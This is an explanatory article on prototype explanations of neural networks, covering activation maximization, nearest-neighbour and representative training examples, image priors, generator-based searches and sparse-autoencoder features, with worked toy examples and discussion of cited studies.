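# Prototype-based explanations of neural networks: optimal inputs and best-fitting training examples

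## What counts as a prototype explanation?

A prototype explanation describes what a neural network has learned by giving an example. Suppose someone wants to know what a network that classifies photographs of objects has learned about dumbbells. A prototype explanation would be a picture, which is easier to understand than an exact formula with millions of terms. A computer may generate the picture to make the network's "dumbbell" output as high as possible, or the picture may come from the network's training photographs.

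Researchers want prototypes mostly for checking networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting artifacts in its data. Examples of what drives the network's outputs are one way to catch this. A person must be able to judge the example by looking at it, so the reference entry *Prototypes* recommends the method for images, short texts and tables with few columns.

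The word "prototype" has no settled meaning. Different authors use it for examples that answer different questions, and these examples can differ even for a very simple classifier.

### Inside a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this with layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, over many labelled examples, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels.

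In image networks, neurons usually come in channels. A channel is one pattern detector repeated at every position in the image, so it responds to a vertical edge, for example, wherever the edge is. "Unit" means a single neuron or a single channel.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines logits as a model's outputs before normalization. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats the logit as the evidence for a class, and the probability as how likely the class is given the evidence for all the classes.

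A class's softmax probability can rise even when its logit stays the same. If the logit is 2 for "dumbbell" and 1 for the only other class, softmax gives "dumbbell" a probability of 0.73. If the other logit falls to −2, the probability rises to 0.98, although the "dumbbell" logit is still 2. A request for the input that maximizes "the output" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the logit or the probability.

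The hidden layers lie between the picture and the logits. An input's representation at a layer is the list of activations it produces there. Two photographs that differ in nearly every pixel can have almost the same representation.

A gradient lists how fast a chosen output would change if each number in the input rose slightly while the others stayed the same. A computer can calculate the gradient of a logit with respect to every pixel of a photograph, and a small enough step along the gradient raises the logit.

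### One score, three answers

A hypothetical classifier reduces each photograph to two numbers, the amount of metal (a) and the amount of bare arm (b). Its logit for "dumbbell" is 3a + b. The gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so a little more metal raises the logit three times as much as the same amount of extra arm.

Now ask which input would score highest. As it stands there is no answer, because doubling both numbers always doubles a positive score. Researchers get round this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the input. With a penalty of half the squared length of (a, b), the quantity to maximize becomes

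3a + b − (a² + b²)/2.

The score minus the penalty has gradient (3 − a, 1 − b), which is zero only at (3, 1). There the score is 10 and the penalty is 5, so the difference is 5, the highest value any input reaches. An input found this way is called an optimal input, and the search for it is called activation maximization. Montavon and colleagues set up the problem for real networks in the same form, using the logarithm of the class probability as the score and an adjustable multiple of the input's squared length as the penalty.

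The penalty is a choice that affects the optimal input. Halving it moves the optimal input to (6, 2). The classifier's weights determine the ratio of three parts metal to one part arm, and whoever sets the penalty determines the overall amount. In a deep network, these two influences are harder to separate. Montavon and colleagues report that for image classifiers, the squared-length penalty yields mostly gray pictures with a few edges and patches of color at strategic places. The gray appears because the penalty favors inputs close to zero.

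A user can also request the training example with the highest score. Suppose the training set holds three photographs, and the classifier receives a new photograph, the query, at (0.8, 2).

| Training example (a, b) | Score 3a + b | Distance from the query (0.8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 2.33 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 3) | 4.5 | 1.04 |

The best-fitting training example by score is (2, 0). It also ranks first if we subtract the penalty from each score. The optimal input, (3, 1), is not among these photographs.

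The third request is for the training example most similar to the query, which is (1, 2) by a wide margin. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits Caruana and colleagues with proposing this kind of explanation in 1999 and compares it to a doctor citing case studies to support a treatment plan.

So the "prototype" is (3, 1), (2, 0) or (1, 2), depending on the request, and each could mislead someone who thought it answered a different request. The photograph at (2, 0) contains no arm, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that arms don't affect the score. The photograph at (1, 2) shows more arm than metal only because the query did too. The point (3, 1) gets the relative weights right, but it doesn't correspond to a real photograph.

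A further drawback of real photographs is that they often show other things alongside the feature that causes the activation. *10.1 Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a channel that responds strongly to images of a dog with a tennis ball. It is impossible to tell from those images alone whether the channel is responding to the dog, the ball or both together. Olah and colleagues favor computed inputs for this reason, arguing that optimization can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

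### Who means what by the word

Montavon and colleagues use "prototype" only for the computed input. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018) do the same in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, listing prototypes separately from methods that select examples from a collection. The entry *Prototypes* instead describes prototypes as instances from the dataset that explain the system's behavior locally, meaning for particular inputs.

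The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls finding a similar case and selecting a representative one "basically the same thing", with different measures of similarity. That seems wrong, or at least unhelpful, because only finding a similar case requires a query.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes similar examples, which are specific to one query, from prototypes, which are samples representative of a class or the whole dataset. It treats generated images that maximize a class's score as a separate category.

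Their definition adds another sense of "prototype", though, because they note that most methods select such prototypes without using the model. In the invented example, the training photograph closest to the average of all three is (1, 2), and it would still be (1, 2) if the score were a + 3b or any other formula. A prototype of this kind summarizes the data, and we can learn about the network from it only indirectly.

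The nearest neighbor has the same problem, at least when distance is measured between raw inputs, as in the table, because that calculation doesn't use the score. Poché and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to measure distance between the network's representations, often at the last hidden layer, so that similarity reflects the network's own processing. This can change which example is nearest. If the representation were only the score, (0.5, 3) would replace (1, 2) as the nearest neighbor, because its score of 4.5 is closest to the query's 4.4.

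Some evidence supports using late layers. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compared a network's layers and found that nearest neighbors in the last layer's representation came closest to reproducing the network's decision boundary.

### Explaining a class and explaining a decision

Researchers call the optimal input and the highest-scoring training example global explanations because both concern the class "dumbbell" as a whole. The nearest neighbor is a local explanation because it concerns how the network processed one photograph.

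Montavon and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a person can make sense of, such as images. They define an explanation as the collection of features in that domain that contributed to a decision for a given example. On these definitions, (3, 1) is an interpretation of "dumbbell" and not an explanation, so the common phrase "prototype explanation" is strictly a misnomer. The nearest neighbor fits neither definition well, because it relates to one decision but is a whole example rather than a set of contributing features.

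Blandfort and colleagues object that this use of "interpretation" is counterintuitive, because people usually interpret a concrete thing, such as a text or a picture, to arrive at a meaning. They therefore define interpretation as a mapping from inputs to meanings, which makes the classifier itself a case of interpretation. They have a point about ordinary English, but their objection is to the term, and describing a class still differs from accounting for a decision whatever the two are called.

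Montavon and colleagues show why computing an optimal input near the query does not get one from the first to the second. In the invented example, this means adding a second penalty of η times half the squared distance from (0.8, 2), where η sets how tightly the search stays near the query. The optimum is then a weighted average of (3, 1) and the query, with weights 1 and η. At η = 1 it is (1.9, 1.5), and at η = 9 it is (1.02, 1.9). As η grows, the optimum approaches the query, and returning the query explains nothing about it. Montavon and colleagues conclude that for a single decision one should instead ask which features of the input make it representative of the class.

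A heat map answers that question by scoring the parts of the given input. For the query, it assigns 2.4 of the 4.4 points to metal and 2 to arm. A counterfactual is the closest input that would have received a different prediction, so it shows where the decision changes rather than what the class is like.

Class-level and case-level examples also go wrong in different ways. A class may have several distinct forms, and a single optimal input tends to show only one of them. Olah and colleagues give the example of dogs, which a classifier has to recognize both from close-ups of the face and from wider profile shots.

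A person shown a nearest neighbor may not see why it counts as similar. Poché and colleagues imagine two red, round objects that a person assumes are similar because of their color, while the model relies on their shape. Something like this happens with the query and its neighbor (1, 2). Both photographs show far more arm than metal, so a viewer would assume the arm links them, but metal supplies 3 of the neighbor's 5 points. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a user who cannot understand why two cases are considered similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

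### Finished networks and networks built on prototypes

All the methods above are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained network without changing its weights. The alternative, often called ante-hoc, is to build a network that classifies inputs by comparing them with prototypes. ProtoPNet, which started this line of work for images, learns a set of prototypical parts during training and classifies a new image by its similarity to them.

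Suppose a classifier stores the point (1, 2) and labels anything within a distance of 1 as "dumbbell". The query gets that label because it is 0.2 away from the stored point, and deleting the point changes the decision. In contrast, if (1, 2) is deleted from the photographs used to explain the finished classifier with the score 3a + b, the query still scores 4.4, because the calculation does not use the photograph, which only illustrates the result.

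Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) object in *ProDG* that networks with built-in prototypes need specialized architectures and extensive retraining from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive. Even so, *DGPExplainer* (2026), a paper on networks that process changing graphs, describes research on built-in prototypes as relatively extensive and research on post-hoc prototypes as still relatively limited. That comparison seems to leave out much of the work on optimal inputs, which is usually called feature visualization.

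Borycki and colleagues propose a post-hoc system that combines features of most of these categories. It takes a trained image classifier, replaces one layer's channels with new combinations of them, and adjusts the last layer to keep every logit the same. For each new channel, it then tunes the text input of a separate image generator until the generated pictures activate that channel strongly and the others weakly. To explain a photograph, the system ranks the channels by their contribution to the predicted class and shows generated pictures for the top few.

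The pictures are therefore computed prototypes of units, but which ones are displayed depends on a single decision. The method needs no access to the original data, which is its main advantage in fields such as healthcare. However, it adds a second network, the generator. *DGPExplainer* cautions that a post-hoc prototype may be an artifact of the method that extracted it, and here some of what the viewer sees comes from the generator.

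## How is an optimal input computed?

To compute an optimal input, a search algorithm changes an image in small steps that increase a chosen activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and named it activation maximization. It computes gradients as training does, but uses them to adjust the input instead of the weights.

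### The search, step by step

Let h(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for the input x. Erhan and colleagues set out to find

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here "arg max" means the input that gives the highest value, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Fixing the length at ρ keeps the input from growing without limit, as the penalty did in the dumbbell example. For the score 3a + b, a length of √10 gives (3, 1) again, and any other length gives the same three-to-one ratio of metal to arm.

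Their search runs as follows:

1. Fill the image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Take a step along the gradient: x ← x + α · ∂h/∂x, where α is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Later methods often drop step 4 and subtract a penalty from the activation instead. With the penalty used in the dumbbell example, the gradient at (a, b) is (3 − a, 1 − b). A search from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5 goes like this:

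| Steps taken | Point (a, b) | Score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.75) | 7.5 | 2.81 | 4.69 |
| 3 | (2.625, 0.875) | 8.75 | 3.83 | 4.92 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to (3, 1), where the difference is 5. A step size of 1 would reach that point in one step. With a step size of 2, the input would alternate between (6, 2) and (0, 0) forever. Nobody knows the best step size for a real network in advance, so people find one by trial and error. Erhan and colleagues found that a single step size worked for all the units in a layer.

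### Why there can be several answers

The dumbbell example has only one peak because its score has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, because neurons switch on and off.

Adding one hidden neuron to the classifier can create a second peak. Suppose the neuron computes 3b − 2a, replaces negative values with zero and adds the result to the logit. It responds when the arm dominates the photograph, perhaps because someone is lifting the dumbbell. A search from (0, 0) follows the same path as before and ends at (3, 1), because the new neuron's activation stays at zero throughout. A search from (0, 1) goes to (0.5, 2.5), then (0.75, 3.25), and approaches (1, 4), where the score minus the penalty is 8.5. Both endpoints are local optima, meaning that no small change to the input improves on them. Running only the first search would give no sign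 of the better optimum.

Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They used two early kinds of deep network, trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on photograph patches of 12 × 12 pixels. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images. To their surprise, most searches produced roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. They also fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units in the layer and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from.

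On slightly larger images, patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged to a single optimum, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the data were simple. Even so, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reports that different random starts often give similar results on larger classifiers too. Such agreement is weak evidence that a unit has only one peak, because all the starts may lead to the same peak even when it has others. This would happen in the dumbbell example if every starting image contained at least twice as much metal as arm.

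### What to maximize

The procedure works for any number that the network computes from the input. *Feature Visualization* lists the usual choices. Maximizing one neuron produces a pattern at one position in the image, while maximizing a channel favors the pattern at every position. DeepDream, a technique known for its surreal pictures, maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

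For a class, the choice is between the logit and the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit. They had trained a classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they looked for the image x that maximizes

S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S(x) is the class's logit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search began with an image of zeros. Since the network's training images were centered on zero, Simonyan and colleagues added the average training image to the result at the end.

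Simonyan and colleagues decided against maximizing the probability because a search can raise it by lowering the logits of other classes, as in the earlier two-class example. When they tried it, the images were less visually distinct, which they took as confirmation of this reasoning.

*Feature Visualization* reports the same preference but offers another possible reason, that softmax makes the optimization harder. This is mathematically plausible. The gradient of a class's probability p is p times the difference between the gradient of the class's own logit and the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. If a noise image gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, the factor p makes the gradient tiny. However, Olah and colleagues also tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimize, and it seemed no better than the raw probability.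 That result counts somewhat against this explanation.

Maximizing the probability is still useful for finding what distinguishes a class. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximizes the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate the "impala" output strongly too, sometimes more strongly than the "hartebeest" output. They recommend maximizing the softmax value or its logarithm to get an image that is selective for one unit.

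The two objectives can produce very different inputs. Suppose the only alternative to "dumbbell" is "barbell", with a logit of 3a. The original dumbbell logit is 3a + b, so the metal cancels out and only the arm affects the probability. With the same penalty as before, the logarithm of the "dumbbell" probability is highest at about (0, 0.4), which contains no metal. This input shows reasonably well what separates a dumbbell from a barbell, but it is a very poor guide to what the network takes a dumbbell to be.

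### Why the result often looks like noise

For a network that classifies photographs, the basic search usually produces an image that no person can recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show one for "bell pepper". The network assigns the image to that class with a highly active output, but the image consists of high-frequency patterns, in which pixel values change sharply over very short distances.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the gradient of a logit has an average size of 0.01 per number. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit would then increase it by about 15, as long as the gradient stayed roughly constant. If the numbers range from 0 to 1, a person would barely notice a change of 0.01. The search can therefore get a high activation from many tiny changes that don't add up to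 an object.

That doesn't explain why the changes form high-frequency patterns in particular. *Feature Visualization* points to the operations that shrink an image as it passes from layer to layer. They make the gradient larger at some pixels than at their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern, and the search copies this pattern into the image. The article considers this an important part of the cause but not a full explanation.

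An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong output, such as a photograph of a school bus altered so that a classifier labels it "ostrich". One can be made by almost the same method as activation maximization, except that the search starts from a real photograph and must stay close to it.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used the same approach for both purposes. To make an adversarial example, they maximized the logit of a wrong class for 30 steps while limiting how much any pixel value could change. The limit was 0.01 for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, and 0.05 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. With these small changes, a network classified a photograph of a ladybug as a monarch butterfly, though the photograph looked nearly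 unchanged. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the transformer's larger limit may reflect greater robustness, but they illustrate the attack with only three photographs, too few to establish which network is easier to fool.

The noisy input produces a high activation, so the search has worked as intended. But the input is unlike anything the network normally receives. Researchers therefore add priors, which push the search towards images that resemble real ones.

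### Simple ways to get a recognizable image

The squared-length penalty is the oldest of these after the fixed length. At each step it shrinks every pixel value towards zero by the same proportion, so a pixel stays far from zero only if it contributes enough to the activation. This removes extreme values but does little about noise, because the penalty doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. For example, the rows 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 both have a squared length of 4.

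Total variation does distinguish the two rows. It adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, which gives 1 for the first row and 7 for the second. Subtracting it from the objective produces smoother areas with fewer boundaries. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. But both methods weaken the sharp edges of real objects along with the noise. *Feature Visualization* notes that a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves edges, is a slight improvement.

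With random transformations, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, then computes the gradient for the altered version. This helps keep very fine patterns from building up. For example, shifting a checkerboard with one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps the light and dark squares, so a checkerboard that raised the activation before the shift will tend to lower it afterwards. Over many steps these contributions largely cancel. A broad curve or patch of color is almost the same after the shift, so it keeps growing.

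The transformations can be small. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale of up to 5 percent, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and then another shift of up to 8 pixels.

The last remedy is to optimize in frequency space, which means adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into wave strengths, and the inverse transform converts them back. The search also uses a scaling that makes broad waves easier to change than fine ones.

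For example, the values of two neighboring pixels can be written as s + d/4 and s − d/4, where s is their average and d controls their difference. For pixel gradients of equal size, a gradient step on s and d moves the pixels 16 times as far when the gradients have the same sign as when they have opposite signs. Every pair of pixel values is still possible, so the optima stay the same, but the search takes a different path, which can lead to a different local optimum.

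*Feature Visualization* combined this with a similar treatment of color, since the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The images looked much better and formed sooner. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it away from noise. When they removed the other priors, the method still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, but the searches kept improving slowly and had not converged even after many steps.

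Researchers usually combine several of these remedies. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced hand-made priors designed to work together, because earlier optimal images had been hard to recognize. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized each image in frequency space for 1,000 steps, using random transformations, on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. The "ladybug" images from all four networks had red and black spots. Those from MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the insect across the picture, while the transformer's images were more diffuse.

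Zhu and Cangelosi see a trend towards more abstract images in larger networks. They compared four networks, and the largest was also the only transformer, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. They also report that the optimization becomes harder as networks grow, especially for large transformers.

None of these priors ensures that the picture contains one whole object. The "bell pepper" images that Nguyen and colleagues collected from several methods often show scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned to recognize shiny green skin rather than the shape of a pepper. The search could equally be the cause, because adding another patch of skin easily raises the activation, while coordinating thousands of pixels into one pepper is hard. Starting from an average of real photographs or concentrating changes near the center helps somewhat. Using a second network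 trained to generate realistic images helps much more, but introduces its own problems.

### When one image is not enough

Even a clear optimal image can mislead if the unit responds to several kinds of input. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimal image shows a pair of eyes and downward curves, which suggests that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. But a set of more varied images for the same unit included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the better guess was that the unit detects fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

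To get the varied images, Olah and colleagues optimized several at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the computer builds a table G. The entry G(i, j) multiplies the activation of channel i by that of channel j at each position and adds up the products, so the table reflects which patterns occur together but not where they occur. The diversity term is

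−Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b.

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The term therefore lowers the objective when the images share the same combinations of patterns.

This method can create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* mentions unrelated eyes appearing in the images. It also describes a unit that responds to balls, whose varied images did not separate neatly into soccer balls, golf balls and tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, that someone has to decide how different the images should be and how to measure the difference.

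Starting points taken from data avoid some of this. One method groups similar training images, averages each group, and starts a separate search from each average. In the dumbbell example with the extra neuron, a group of photographs that show mostly arm would give a start near (0, 1) and lead the search to the optimum at (1, 4). The variety then comes from real differences between images, but the method requires access to the training data and can miss a response that no group represents.

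### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sometimes the varied images have no common theme. *Feature Visualization* found a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and concluded that single neurons may be the wrong thing to visualize. A network can represent a concept as a combination of activations across many neurons, and a single neuron can be part of many combinations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network used to find these combinations. It converts a representation into a list of feature activations and then reconstructs the representation from the list. A training penalty keeps most features inactive for any one input. *ADAPT* (2026), which concerns language models, describes these features as more likely than individual neurons to correspond to a single property of the input.

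Activation maximization works on these features with almost no change. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 activations near the end of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. He then searched for the image x that maximizes

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x),

where φ(x) is the activation of the chosen feature and TV is total variation. The search starts from random noise. At every step the computer shifts, rescales and rotates the image, passes it through the classifier and then through the first half of the autoencoder, and adjusts the pixels along the gradient. For a feature associated with golf balls, the noise first developed circular shapes and then the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

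This is a fairly easy case because the classifier had only ten classes and one feature typically dominated each class. The image is therefore close to what a search on the "golf ball" logit might be expected to show. Flovik found that classes shared features more when there were 100 of them. His features can also take negative values, and he selected them by the absolute value of their average activation. If a feature is strongly negative for a class, maximizing it would show the opposite of how the network represents that class.

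The picture alone also doesn't show that the network relies on the feature. Flovik tested this separately by changing the classifier's final weights. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero but had little effect on other classes.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains an autoencoder whose features are shared between several networks, then computes a separate optimal input for the same feature in each network. Differences between the resulting images can reveal what each network associates with the shared concept. *ADAPT* uses the same basic objective for features of language models, but searches for words instead of pixel values.

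## How is an optimal input kept close to real data, and what can that hide?

Hand-made priors penalize particular signs of an unnatural image, such as abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. A data model is more general because it estimates how probable an input is among real inputs, and the search adds that estimate to its objective. The result looks more like real data, but it is harder to tell which parts come from the network and which from the data model.

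### The most probable input for a class

Montavon and colleagues replace the squared-length penalty with a data model and maximize

log p(class | x) + log p(x).

Here p(class | x) is the probability that the network gives the class for the input x, and p(x) is the data model's estimate of how probable x is. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | class) = p(class | x) · p(x) / p(class).

Taking logarithms gives

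log p(x | class) = log p(class | x) + log p(x) − log p(class).

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which input scores highest. Maximizing the sum therefore finds the most probable input for the class. This holds only up to modeling error, because the data model is approximate and what the network has learned about the class includes mistakes.

The squared-length penalty is a special case. The log density of a normal distribution centered on zero is a constant minus a multiple of the squared length, so the penalty amounts to a data model in which plain gray is the most probable image.

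Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned the sum into a search with this step:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(class | x)/∂x + noise.

The first gradient moves the image towards real images of any kind, and the second moves it towards the class. The noise helps the search reach varied images. The first gradient, that of log p(x), is estimated with a network trained to remove noise from images. The change this network makes to an image, divided by the variance of the noise it was trained to remove, approximates the gradient.

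Setting ε₁ and ε₂ separately improved the search. But unequal values give the prior more or less weight than Bayes' rule does, so the result is no longer strictly the most probable input for the class. The noise-removing network modeled images poorly when it worked directly on pixels, and the search moved slowly from one kind of image to another.

### Searching through an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for a code instead of an image. They maximized

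h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where y is the code, G(y) is the generated picture and h is the activation of the chosen unit. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The gradient runs from the unit back through the classifier to the picture, then through the generator to the code.

Their generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. It was trained to generate pictures that were close to the original photograph, produced similar activations, and were classified as real by a second network. During the search, they also kept each number in the generator's input code within a range based on the codes of real photographs, which substantially improved the pictures.

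The results looked far more realistic than earlier optimal inputs. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. Picture quality was highest for networks with CaffeNet's design and lower for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which have different designs. A poor picture may therefore result from a mismatch between the classifier and the generator rather than a fault in the classifier.

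The pictures also varied little. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the search kept producing a close-up of one plant against a green background. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* treats this as a defect and adds a learned prior on the codes, which made the pictures about as varied as random photographs of cardoons. But the nine training photographs that activated the "cardoon" unit most resembled the earlier, less varied pictures. The earlier pictures may therefore be a better guide to what activates the unit most.

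Another weakness, which Montavon and colleagues point out, is that a probable code need not produce a probable image. Suppose a generator turns a one-number code into the brightness of an image, and the codes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Codes between −0.5 and 0.5 make up 38 percent of the total. If the generator spreads them evenly over brightness levels from 0 to 10, each unit of brightness contains 3.8 percent of the images. Codes between 0.5 and 1.5 make up only 24 percent, but if the generator puts them all between levels 10 and 11, that one unit contains 24 percent of the images. A code near 0 is then more probable than a code near 1, but the image it produces is less probable.

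In *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) explained a network that detects singing in short music recordings. To the network's score they added λ log p(z), the weighted log probability of the generator's input code z. They argued that for a well-trained generator, log p(z) should be roughly proportional to the log probability of the generated recording.

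The generator's input codes consist of 128 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable code is all zeros, but nearly every code drawn this way has a Euclidean length close to 11.3, the square root of 128. A large λ therefore pulls the search towards the all-zero code, which is unlike the codes the generator received in training.

To choose λ and two other settings, Mishra and colleagues generated 50 examples with each of 27 combinations of values and compared the examples' scores with those of the 50 highest-scoring training excerpts. They added the squared difference between the mean scores to the squared difference between the standard deviations, and preferred the combination with the lowest total. The best combination changed the generator's initial output only slightly, while the worst produced sparse, unrealistic sounds with scores of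 up to 78.

This is less subjective than picking the result that looks best. But it discards any input that scores far above real recordings, even though such an input could be a sign that something is wrong with the network.

### What a strong prior can hide

Montavon and colleagues compared three priors on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The first penalized the squared distance from the average image of the digit. The second was a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of network that estimates log p(x) directly. The third was a generator with a penalty on the distance from the digit's average code. The classifier assigned every prototype to the intended digit with full certainty, but only the second and third priors gave sharp, realistic digits. Since the classifier was the same each time, the extra realism must have come from the priors.

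The dumbbell example shows how this can mislead. Suppose real photographs cluster around one part metal and two parts arm, and a data model describes them with a normal distribution centered on (1, 2) with variance v for each number. Using the score 3a + b in place of log p(class | x), the objective is

3a + b − ((a − 1)² + (b − 2)²)/(2v),

which is highest at (1 + 3v, 2 + v). If the network ignored arms and its score were just 3a, the optimum would be (1 + 3v, 2).

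| Variance v | Optimum for 3a + b | Optimum for 3a |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (301, 102) | (301, 2) |
| 1 | (4, 3) | (4, 2) |
| 0.1 | (1.3, 2.1) | (1.3, 2) |

With a variance of 100, the prior is weak. The optimal inputs for the two networks are very different, but neither resembles a photograph. With a variance of 0.1, both inputs look realistic and show much of the arm. A viewer could not tell which network uses the arm, because nearly all of the arm in both images comes from the prior.

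Whether an overfitted prior or one that is too weak is worse depends on the purpose. For validating a network, Montavon and colleagues warn especially against an overfitted prior, one that follows its own training data too closely. The search then mostly maximizes p(x), which can hide interesting failures of the network. A slightly underfitted prior can be enough for validation, even one that simply favors natural colors. For learning about a class that the network already predicts correctly, a prior that is too weak is the greater danger, because the optimum may lie far from the data and not represent the class.

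A generator trained on photographs may add grass around a lawn mower whether or not the grass raises the activation of the "lawn mower" unit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if the picture computed for this unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. That inference is reasonable when the search uses a weak prior, but less so with such a generator.

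They tested how much their generator determines the pictures. They trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half with ordinary photographs and half with altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one classifier, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. Although the generator was unchanged, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colors and washed-out detail.

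So the generator did not make every picture look normal. But these alterations affect whole photographs, and a fault may involve only a small detail, such as a watermark in one corner. The generator also had trouble drawing some ordinary features, such as the faces of people and animals.

### Keeping the prior weak

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, returned to simple priors. They maximize the class's logit minus a penalty on large differences between adjacent pixels, and randomly rescale, rotate and shift the image at each step. They optimize the pixels directly because they found that working in frequency space made the images less representative of the class. Before the search, they adjust a random image until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability.

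Tagade and Rumbelow define a prototype as an input that maximizes the logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those of real inputs. They account for that closeness only in their choice of transformations, not in the objective. They tried 125 combinations and chose the one whose "goldfish" image gave activations most similar to the average over 100 real goldfish photographs. The best five combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, so the choice among them was nearly arbitrary. This step used real photographs, although they describe the method as independent of data.

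Weak priors should make a network's faults more likely to appear in an optimal input, and Tagade and Rumbelow give two possible cases from ResNet-18. In one, the image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face. They then collected photographs of people in gowns, and the network correctly classified 72.5 percent of those showing lighter-skinned people and 60 percent of those showing darker-skinned people.

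They report collecting 50 photographs per group. A gap of 12.5 points between groups of that size has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be chance. 72.5 percent of 50 isn't a whole number, so the actual group sizes must have been somewhat different. They report that light-skinned people are overrepresented in the training data, which makes the bias more plausible.

The second case is more convincing. The image for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed much less of a face than the one for "academic gown", and the researchers predicted that a face would make the network confuse the two. Accuracy on photographs of mortarboards fell from 92.3 percent without a face to 70.5 percent with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, even though none of the photographs contained a gown.

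### Fixing the frequencies

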